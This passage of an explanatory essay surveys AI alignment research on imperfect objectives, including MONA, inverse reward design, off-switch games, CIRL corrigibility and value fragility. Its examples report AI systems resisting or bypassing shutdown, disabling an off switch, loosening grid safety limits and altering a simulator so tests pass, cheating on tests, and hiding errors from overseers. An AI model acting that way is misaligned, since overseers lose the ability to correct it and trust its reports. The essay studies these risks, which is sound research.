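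The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move. In Go this limit would only make the agent worse, because the rules define winning exactly. When the objective may be wrong, an overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling move is a discovery or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first. They proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

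Approval is also hard to produce. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the grid experiment with a learned approval signal. The agents trained for fewer steps than the original's roughly one million, and they didn't optimise enough to do the task well. Longer training might help them do the task, or it might bring back the hack, because a learned approval signal is another proxy.

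## Does treating the objective as uncertain evidence protect against error?

The limits in the last section restrict how a system pursues an objective that it otherwise takes at face value. Another approach is to have the system treat the objective as uncertain evidence of what its designers want. The system considers what else they might have meant, and acts cautiously or asks when the possible meanings call for different actions.

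### Inferring what the designer meant

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from how people write reward functions. A designer thinks of some training situations and picks a score that produces good behaviour in them. The score is then good evidence of what she wants in those situations and weak evidence about any others. As a formula:

P(score | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the score produces in training)

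Here β is the designer's skill at choosing scores. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward, given the score she chose.

Suppose a robot has to cross a field, and the designer's training map contains only dirt and grass. A detour takes 10 steps, all on dirt, and a shortcut takes 6 steps, 4 of them on grass. The designer can write a score that produces either route, and she writes the one that produces the detour. Each step subtracts 1 from a route's value. If grass matters, and each grass square subtracts a further 2, the detour is worth −10 and the shortcut −14. If grass doesn't matter, the shortcut is worth −6. With β = 0.5, a designer who cares about grass writes the detour score 88% of the time, and one who doesn't care writes it 12% of the time. A robot that started with even odds should now be 88% sure that grass matters.

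The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. On a map without lava, each route has the same value whether the penalty for lava is 100 or zero. A designer who wants the robot to avoid lava is therefore as likely to have written this score as one who doesn't care about lava, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is harmless.

### Why doubt also needs caution

Suppose the robot is now in a field where the 6-step route crosses one square of lava, and it assigns a 1% probability to lava carrying a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 7 for the short route and 10 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected value walks through the lava. It behaves as it would if it were certain that the average of the candidate rewards was the true reward.

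Hadfield-Menell's group therefore plan for the worst case. They sample candidate rewards, score each route by the candidate that gives it the lowest value, and choose the route with the highest score. The lava route could incur a penalty of 106, so the robot goes around. If the 1% estimate is accurate, this is too cautious on average. It makes more sense as insurance against that estimate being wrong.

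Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point for measuring rewards. If the designers measure every reward relative to the detour, the detour scores 0 under all candidate reward functions, and the robot takes another route only if that route is better under all of them. In an initial comparison, measuring against typical training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

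In the main experiments, lava covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. A robot that took the score literally often walked into the lava, while the cautious one reliably avoided it when its sensors identified terrain directly. The method also helped when two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings, because the robot preferred targets that both identified. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

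Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a giant pot of gold. The candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward, and the experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features. The model also treats the designer's mistakes as random, with no lasting bias.

The method also relies on the score having worked in training. If the robot had already been parking in the loading bay with the faulty counter during training, and nobody had noticed, it would infer by this method that the company wants it parked there. Inverse reward design protects against errors that first matter in new situations, so it is closer to a remedy for the blue doors problem than for overoptimisation.

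Collecting more evidence can reduce uncertainty about the objective. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each reward as an observation of the same true reward. This was less work for the designers and gave better results overall. The robot could also ask about the lava, and Hadfield-Menell's group expected such questions to be essential.

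### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the simplest version of the problem to study whether a robot that is uncertain about its objective has an incentive to ask a human before acting. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (for a value of 0), or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Its objective is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action is.

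Suppose a robot's action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. A human who knows the action's value and never errs would allow it only when it is good, so deferring to that human has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The robot therefore gains 0.9 in expected value by leaving its off switch alone, and it needs no special instruction to do so.

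The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 0.25, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People aren't perfect judges, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.7 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 3 × e = 1.4 − 2.3e

This is better than 0.5 only when e is below about 0.39. *The Off-Switch Game* instead assumes that people err less when more is at stake. In one version of this model, where the human blocks the good action 12% of the time and allows the bad one 5% of the time, deferring is worth 1.19. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does not assume this particular model of human error.

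A robot that is more confident in the action tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 39% of the time |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | never better |

The last row shows no benefit. A robot that gives the bad case zero probability is indifferent between acting and asking a human who never errs, and any chance of human error makes it prefer to act. This is true even if the bad case is possible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, where an AI defers to a human of limited rationality only if it is uncertain.

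Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Making the robot very unsure doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it wrongly puts the chance of the good case at 0.3 and correctly assumes that people err a quarter of the time. It then estimates the value of deferring at slightly below zero and switches itself off, although deferring is actually worth 0.83. In the paper's calculations, the system is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

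The human is also the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could disable the switch, learn the action's value some other way and then decide, it would get the full 1.4 no matter how often people erred. The paper calls this an important limitation. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only while people know something it can't learn without them.

### More rounds and costly questions

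The original game also lasts one round and has no penalty for asking questions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes these assumptions one at a time. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework in which a robot serves a person whose values it must learn. Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

Suppose a robot is playing a game of 100 rounds, and the human answers its first proposal with "switch off". The robot learns that this action is bad, but a different action might be good in the remaining 99 rounds, so it does nothing for a round and then proposes something else. This is easy to fix by giving the human a third answer, "wait". If she says "switch off" when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that its other options aren't good either.

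Human error is harder to correct in longer games, because the robot proposes whole plans and people judge long plans badly. Asking about one small action at a time would help, but it requires many questions, and a household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be safe but almost useless. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.7 in the example above and the human never errs, deferring is worth 0.7 and still beats acting at once. With an error rate of 10%, the value of deferring falls to 0.47, and the robot acts without asking.

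A commenter on the post doubted that people can safely judge small actions, because someone asked to approve single bits sent over an internet connection would not know what they were approving.

The failures in these games are mostly mild, since the robot usually pauses or looks for more information and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. The post therefore suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. That is reasonable for a robot that represents its own uncertainty accurately, but the robot in the next case does not.

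### A robot with an error in its reward model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot whose code may contain a programmer's mistake. The robot chooses between a safe job worth 1 and a risky job that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky job has. Independently of that value, there is a 10% chance that the robot's code contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

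A robot with the error thinks the risky job is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that job whatever the human says. It is still uncertain about the human's values, but the safe job is not better under any of the possibilities it considers. The error coincides with the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.9, so no strategy for the human gives a positive average result.

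Adding a shutdown command helps if obedience is hard-coded, but not if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. With hard-coded obedience, the human recommends the safe job and orders a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. This policy earns 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route where nobody can give the command, it does.

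Carey tries two repairs. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a robot that is working correctly shut down, so it does nothing useful. The second is a reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot can gain even slightly from it, for example by reusing the switch's parts.

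The same problems arise if the reward function is right but the robot's prior probabilities are wrong. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that people can check rigorously, rather than on an entire model of human values being free of critical errors. This is persuasive for the off switch, because people need it most when something else in the system is broken. It doesn't refute the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*, because the theorem assumes correct beliefs. *The Off-Switch Game* also warns that an overconfident system will be hard to correct.

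*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) also does not derive deference from uncertainty. It proposes a system with five separate objectives, including deference, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth, weighted so that these come before the task reward. Nayebi proves that such a system is corrigible in an off-switch game where neither the human nor the system sees everything. Designers would still have to specify the deference objective correctly, though that may be easier than specifying everything people value.

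### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption but keep a perfectly rational human who shares the robot's goal. In their main example, the robot has a program for deleting the human's files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows whether the program is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

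| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing about the program. She blocks it on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and allows it on version 2.0, where the average is +2, so the expected value is 1. The best joint plan is for the robot to run legacy programs at once and wait only with modern ones. The human then knows that a waiting robot has a modern program, and the expected value rises to 1.75. Under this plan, the robot bypasses the human half the time even though it shares her objective exactly.

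The robot can always defer to a human who has all of its information, and it never needs to defer if it has all of hers. When each has information the other lacks, giving the human more can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best robot always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one of the two types of program without asking if she sees the whole number. Adding a single message to the robot's vocabulary can also change it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

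These plans give the human the highest possible value under the stated payoffs, but Garber and colleagues argue that those payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. If running a legacy program on version 2.0 actually wipes the wrong disk and is worth −11, the robot's plan has an expected value of −0.75. If the robot always waited instead, a human who knew the true value would block every program, for a value of 0. The robot gives up this protection to gain 0.75 when the payoffs are right.

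The examples assume that asking questions carries no penalty, there is only one round, and the human is rational. Garber's group leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. The examples show that an AI may not defer to a human even when the human is rational and shares its goals. An earlier section described a similar weakness in human feedback, where the human judged runs from an incomplete log.

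### Values and mistakes look alike

A robot that learns from a person's choices needs a theory of how those choices relate to her values. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that people act optimally apart from random slips. Real mistakes are often systematic, so a better method would have to work out a person's values and mistakes together.

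Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which represents her preferences, and a *planner*, which turns those preferences into actions and contains all her biases. Somebody who always carries an umbrella in the rain may dislike getting wet and plan well, or enjoy getting wet and plan terribly. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because every reward function can still be paired with a planner that fits the new observations.

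The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes hardly any extra code, so "likes being dry, plans well" and "likes being wet, plans backwards" are about equally simple. Two other explanations are simpler still. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In the other, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.

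The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the rest depends on a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and a machine would need some of these too. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the lover of rain, but not the person who wants whatever she does. A machine that assumed people were like her would never help anyone correct a mistake. Asking people what they want helps only if the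 machine also assumes something about how their answers relate to their values.

### How wrong can the model of people be?

Any practical set of assumptions about people will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines how much this matters. They measure error with the STARC distance from the second section, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. They count a model of human behaviour as robust to a given mistake if every reward function that could be inferred with it is within a chosen distance of the true one. They conclude that for the standard models, which assume optimal or noisily optimal behaviour, very mild mistakes can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

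A wrong discount factor shows how this can happen. Suppose a customer can have one parcel now or wait ten steps for another that she values twice as much. Her discount factor is 0.9 per step, so the delayed parcel is worth only 0.70 times as much to her as the first, and she takes the first. If the system assumes a factor of 0.99, it calculates that the delay reduces the second parcel's value by only a tenth. It then infers from her choice that the second parcel is worth at most 1.11 times as much to her as the first, and possibly less than the first. When both parcels are in the van, it may bring her the one she values less.

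Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. If somebody chooses tea over coffee 51% of the time, a shift of two percentage points reverses the inferred preference, which gives the largest possible STARC distance. The mistake hardly matters to her if she is nearly indifferent between the two, but it could matter a lot if she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly. We can't tell which is true from her choices alone.

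The system can also be wrong about which options people had. A customer who accepts a wet parcel may only have been offered wet ones. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues which found that these mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. Such errors matter most when a system uses the inferred values to make decisions the expert never faced. They don't matter much if the aim is only to imitate her, since a wrong reward function can still help to reproduce her behaviour.

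### Can better models or continued learning repair this?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to reduce the error. Researchers can add known human biases to the model of behaviour by hand or try to learn the model from data. Learning it from data still requires assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the sensitivity results as a guide to how much error researchers would have to remove to make the inferences accurate.

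Another approach is to accept that the model will be wrong and consider a wider range of possibilities. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidate rewards for which the probability calculations are feasible. In the discussion under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one contributor preferred using several models of human behaviour to perfecting one, because removing all error from a model of people seemed categorically impossible. Under worst-case planning, however, a wider range leads the robot to take fewer actions, because it accounts for more ways each action could go wrong.

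Continued learning can correct a bad starting belief as long as the system gives the truth some probability, so a broad prior is more important than an accurate one. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that its action is bad, and a human objects 90% of the time when the action is bad and 10% when it is good. Each independent objection multiplies the odds that the action is bad by 9, so after four in a row the robot should put the probability at 87%. If it had started from zero, no number of objections would have changed its belief.

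But the robot has to hear the objections. At 0.1%, acting at once seems to be worth 1.995 and asking only 1.80, so it won't ask unless it expects to face the same choice many more times. Designers could make it ask during an initial period regardless of its beliefs. In a similar proposal by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys for a while, checks whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying if the model doesn't. Carey found that this can fail too. If the robot can't tell two actions apart, its predictions look perfect, but it may still carry out the wrong action.

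*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Milli's group also showed that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. This advantage requires a good model of people, so it is smallest when the designers most need the robot to obey.

It is also unclear how to give today's systems this kind of uncertainty. The robots in these papers calculate with explicit probabilities over reward functions, while a language model's goals, and any uncertainty about them, come from its training. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* thought it would be hard to find a formalism that guarantees corrigibility, and even harder to build a deep-learning system that uses it. They were more hopeful about Christiano's idea that corrigibility might be self-correcting, which the next section examines.

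Experiments by Zhong and colleagues offer a rough parallel. Some of their coding agents cheated far less when they could report a faulty test and stop. The experiments didn't measure whether the agents were uncertain about their objective, but the results suggest that some systems will hand back a doubtful task if given a way to do so. Providing that option is much easier than specifying a correct prior over human values.

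## Would a very capable system with a nearly right goal be nearly safe?

Limits on optimisation and doubt about the objective are both ways of living with an imperfect goal, because nobody expects to write down a perfect one. People have long disagreed about how imperfect the goal can be. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. The argument has roughly four premises:

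- Human values have many separate parts, which evolution produced by a particular route, so other minds need not share them.
- Some of these parts are critical, meaning that losing just one would make the future nearly worthless even if the others survived.
- A system that lacks a critical part has no reason to want it back.
- The system controls the future so thoroughly that nobody else can supply what its goal leaves out.

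Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might value feelings but not what they refer to, and so have the feeling of helping a friend without helping anyone. Yudkowsky grants that losing a value would not always be this bad, and he says the full case relies on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts. The essay does more to illustrate which values might be critical than to prove that critical ones exist.

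A commenter under *On the fragility of values* objected that a system can produce plenty of something without aiming at it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. Many human values are also instrumental, meaning that people want them for what they lead to, so a list of ultimate goals can omit them without losing anything. *Value is Fragile* already answers this in the case of boredom. Trying new things helps with almost any goal, but only until the system finds a good option, after which repeating that option is better for most goals. A critical part therefore has to be something that people want for its own sake and that a system wouldn't produce anyway while pursuing other goals.

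### Leaving a value out, or getting its weight wrong

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that small differences in utility functions may not be catastrophic. (A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it.) People already differ in what they value, and they would probably still differ after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it controlled need not be worse than one controlled by some other person. The boredom example also removes a value entirely. A system trained on a lot of human data may be more likely to get each value slightly wrong than to miss one, just as image generators rarely leave out the nose when they draw a face.

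For the earlier robot that divides 10 units of effort between speed and care, a score that underweights care does far less harm than one that ignores it. The true value was ln(speed) + ln(care), and the score that ignored care drove this down without limit. If the score instead gives care 80% of its proper weight, the robot spends 5.6 units on speed and 4.4 on care, and loses only about 0.01 of a possible 3.22. Even at a tenth of the proper weight, it loses only 1.1.

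The comparison with other people is less reassuring than it looks. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. This definition covers human values too. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. Both would give a patient a painkiller, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians would remove everything that could suffer.

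People with different values have been able to live together partly because none of them could remake the world alone. Grace's comparison therefore works best for an AI that can't do so either. But how much power an AI has may depend on the kind of goal it has. AI Impacts quotes Grace's observation that maximising a utility function quickly creates an interest in controlling everything. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her objections, or that they don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for risk.

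### What "nearly right" can mean

Two goals can be similar in their descriptions, in what they imply about familiar cases, or in the outcomes they lead to under strong optimisation. A very capable system's safety depends on the outcomes, which are the hardest of the three to check. The two kinds of utilitarianism have similar descriptions and agree about most familiar cases, but strongly optimising them leads to opposite outcomes.

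Goals can also have very different descriptions and lead to equally good outcomes. *On the fragility of values* considers a system that maximises U + W, where U is what people want and W is something else. If W always lies between 0 and 1, maximising the sum loses at most 1 unit of U, however long and strange the description of W is. It concludes that values are reasonably robust once somebody has written them as a utility function, but fragile in their initial definition. The bound on the loss is the same guarantee as in the second section, and it still requires the error to be small for every outcome.

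Agreement about most cases is much weaker. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches:

| | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three cases out of four, but it will choose the crash. Twenty switches would give about a million settings, and an AI could be right about all but one of them and still choose the worst.

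Cross and colleagues prove that such a goal exists whenever training allows even one disagreement and people give no outcome the highest possible score. If people give some outcomes the highest score, a catastrophic goal usually has to misjudge all of those as well as the bad one, so it has to contain more errors when people would be fully content with many outcomes.

In a continuous world, an AI's goal can be catastrophic however rarely the AI disagrees with people by more than some tolerance. The proof takes the true value function and adds a very narrow spike at its worst point. The researchers concede that this goal is not particularly natural, and that they have shown only that such goals exist, not how often training would produce one.

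They also consider a restaurant AI that correctly values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. This doesn't contradict the robot example, because the theorem allows the AI to give the two aims any weights, as long as it always prefers more of each. A complete list of human values is therefore not enough for safety, but this does not show that slightly wrong weights are dangerous.

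### How much must a safe objective specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes further and argues that a designer can hardly avoid dangerous goals. In the paper, an objective is *consequentialist* if it rewards outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. The designer in the paper's model writes a proxy reward once, without knowing which environment the system will face. The system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

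The paper defines catastrophe using two reference points. An *uninformed policy*, such as the output of an untrained neural network, uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot following one will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An *uninformed reward* is equally arbitrary, but the system pursuing it may be extremely competent. A superintelligent robot with such a reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between that of the uninformed policy and that of a competent system pursuing an uninformed reward.

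Arbitrary behaviour is safer than skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal. Suppose a robot has a million possible policies, of which 990,000 leave it lying on the floor and the other 10,000 each cause a different disaster. A policy chosen at random is harmless 99% of the time. But a robot that skilfully pursues a random reward function over outcomes will bring about whichever of the 10,001 outcomes ranks highest. Only one of those is harmless, so the result is a disaster 99.99% of the time.

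The theorem also uses *attainability*, the chance that a capable system trying to produce a particular outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1 / highest attainability) × KL divergence between the safety threshold and the comparison value

The comparison value is the average true reward from pursuing the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. The formula treats the threshold and the comparison value as the probabilities that two coins land heads.

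A toy case in the paper explains the formula. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, at random, and that the outcomes fall into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The proxy therefore needs a good favourite in every group. With no information, each favourite is safe 1% of the time. Making it safe half the time requires

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

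per group, or about 2.3 million bits in total. The general formula gives the same result for an attainability of one in a million, a safety threshold of 0.5 and a comparison value of 0.01.

That is about 0.3 megabytes, less than most photographs. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices. The largest experiment by Aouad's group used 300,000, but a large company could collect several million. The formula gives only a minimum, so the designer could need more.

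Marklund and colleagues call the required information prohibitive because they have far more extreme values in mind. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs a company's software, and an outcome is a whole future of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions. But for the KL term to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the comparison value must be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Describing one exact future may well take terabytes, but the designer needs only some safe future, and many details of the logs don't affect safety. The KL term depends on how rare safe futures are, which nobody knows.

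The practical worry behind the theorem doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. It might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix any one failure once they know about it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

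### Independence and a fixed objective

The theorem assumes that learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. But a human wish such as "don't break the parcels" covers a vast number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, and the rewards of different categories are unrelated. They argue that the categories hardly help, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, either everything in a category is attainable or nothing is, so a category is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

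The bound is much lower under a different assumption. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. For example, a delivery robot can deliver parcels unbroken in nearly every town, even though it can't follow any given sequence of movements exactly in most of them. Real categories fall between the two extremes, and the broad ones people use in instructions are probably closer to the one with the lower bound.

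The designer's preferences must also be unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. This is doubtful too, because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit their preferences. Good outcomes are probably easier to reach from the world's current state than from an arbitrary starting point.

The objective in the theorem also never changes. In the toy case, a system that first found out which group was attainable could propose outcomes from that group one at a time. It would need to ask about 100 questions on average to find a safe one, instead of needing 2.3 million bits in advance. Marklund and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which the system keeps using feedback, its own questions and its environment to learn what people want.

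They leave the conditions under which this works to future research. The designer has to judge a proposed outcome correctly before it happens, and the system has to ask honestly. The CUDA example and the off-switch game showed how each can fail. Marklund and colleagues also note that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, so it may not be maximising any reward when people use it. The theorem is most relevant to writing one score and giving it to an unlimited optimiser, a plan few developers would defend.

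### Why a limited system can still be useful

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. However little information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will do better than the best uninformed policy. The system starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting behaviour. The result requires that some of those policies really are better than others.

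The proof uses a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus unrelated noise. A slight increase in pressure makes policies with a higher proxy reward slightly more likely. On average the noise affects good and bad policies equally, so only the true-reward term has a systematic effect. Suppose half the starting policies have a true reward of 1 and half have a true reward of 0, so the variance is 0.25. If the proxy contains 0.1 times the true reward, the average true reward initially rises by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 per unit of pressure.

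The researchers chose this proxy for the proof, and a real proxy might have errors that favour bad policies from the start. The theorem also doesn't show how much pressure is right or how large the gain would be, and the gain could be tiny. The researchers claim in the abstract that constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes", which is more than the theorem shows.

### Catastrophic compared with what?

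In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) stopped using the arbitrary goal as a reference point. They call that approach problematic because it relies on what a highly competent system with an unrelated goal would be likely to achieve, which is much of what people disagree about.

The new definition starts from *baseline value*, the expected value if nobody deploys the system. The other reference point is *orthogonal value*, the expected value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Many courses of events fit that description, so the definition picks the one whose probabilities the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, performance is *η-catastrophic* if it is no higher than

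η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, so its η is close to 0. In the paper's small grid world, past human activity has already brought it close to a good state, and further activity keeps improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a system that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit.

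Marklund and colleagues also give an example from the building game Minecraft, where orthogonal value corresponds to random blocks or empty air in place of a city that players had built. This is a disaster for the players, but better than what a malicious system would do, such as building a city of giant spiders for somebody terrified of them. Which program is simplest depends on the programming language, but the researchers expect any common language to give a similar result. They admit that someone could contrive a language in which the ideal city is the simplest state.

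The choice of reference point also affects the dispute over fragile values. *Value is Fragile* is mostly about how much of the future's potential value would be lost, whereas the new definition concerns whether people end up worse off than they would be without the system. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000 and the future without the system is worth 8. If a system with a slightly wrong goal produces a future worth 50, 95% of the possible value is lost, but the result is still about six times as valuable as the future without the system. Someone could accept that values are fragile and still expect such a system to be an improvement.

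Because the definition uses an average, it can hide a serious risk. With the same baseline of 8 and an orthogonal value of 0, a design with a 90% chance of achieving 20 and a 10% chance of achieving 0 averages 18. That is well above the baseline, so by this definition the design isn't catastrophic to any degree, even though it ends in ruin one time in ten. Anyone using the definition to approve a system would have to check the chance of ruin separately.

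### Can a nearly corrigible system correct itself?

Designers could try to build a system that helps them fix its goal later, rather than getting the goal right at the start. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that corrigibility has a *basin of attraction*, meaning that an approximately corrigible system would help people find and remove its remaining errors, and so become more corrigible. If he is right, designers would only need to make the system corrigible enough to start this process.

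A mind that lacks boredom would not try to correct this flaw, because by its own standards, acquiring boredom would make the future worse. A system that wants to help its designers but misunderstands some of their wishes would want them to correct it. It also needs to know much less about what people value, since it can be badly wrong about what they enjoy and still know that they don't want it to deceive them or disable its off switch.

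A simple model shows what the claim requires. Let x be the size of the system's errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each revision removes a share 0.5 − x of the errors, because a more faulty system helps less, and accidentally adds 0.04:

new x = x − x(0.5 − x) + 0.04

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A system that starts with an error of 0.3 improves to 0.28, then to 0.26, and eventually settles at 0.1, so some error always remains. A system that starts at 0.45 gets worse with every revision because it is outside the basin, whose edge is at 0.4. If each revision adds 0.07 of new error instead of 0.04, there is no basin, and every system gets worse.

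One objection is that some errors remove a system's willingness to accept correction. Carey's robot ignored the human because a sign error in its reward model left it with no reason to defer. Cross and colleagues warn that a utility maximiser could try to get around people's attempts to correct it. A defender of the basin can reply that these systems defer only when they calculate that deferring serves their goal, whereas a corrigible system would accept correction directly. That reply seems right, but training still has to produce this direct disposition rather than something that resembles it.

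The most serious problem is that a system that seeks approval looks very much like a corrigible one. It will accept every correction people make, but it will also hide errors they haven't noticed, as the assistant did with its failed CUDA installation. Corrections based on what people can see would then make the system better at hiding errors, moving it away from the bottom of the basin while it appears to be getting closer. Developers can partly address this problem by checking the system against evidence it doesn't control, and by starting while it is still weak enough for them to understand its work.

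Sudden changes are another difficulty, because the basin argument depends on gradual change. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that behaviour could change abruptly once capability passed a threshold, so a system might be inside the basin before an upgrade and outside it afterwards. Smaller upgrades with tests in between would reduce this risk but slow development.

Even a perfectly corrigible system can do harm if the people correcting it are mistaken about what they want, or if whoever controls it gives it harmful aims. Supporters of corrigibility can accept this, since it leaves people with a problem they can still work on.

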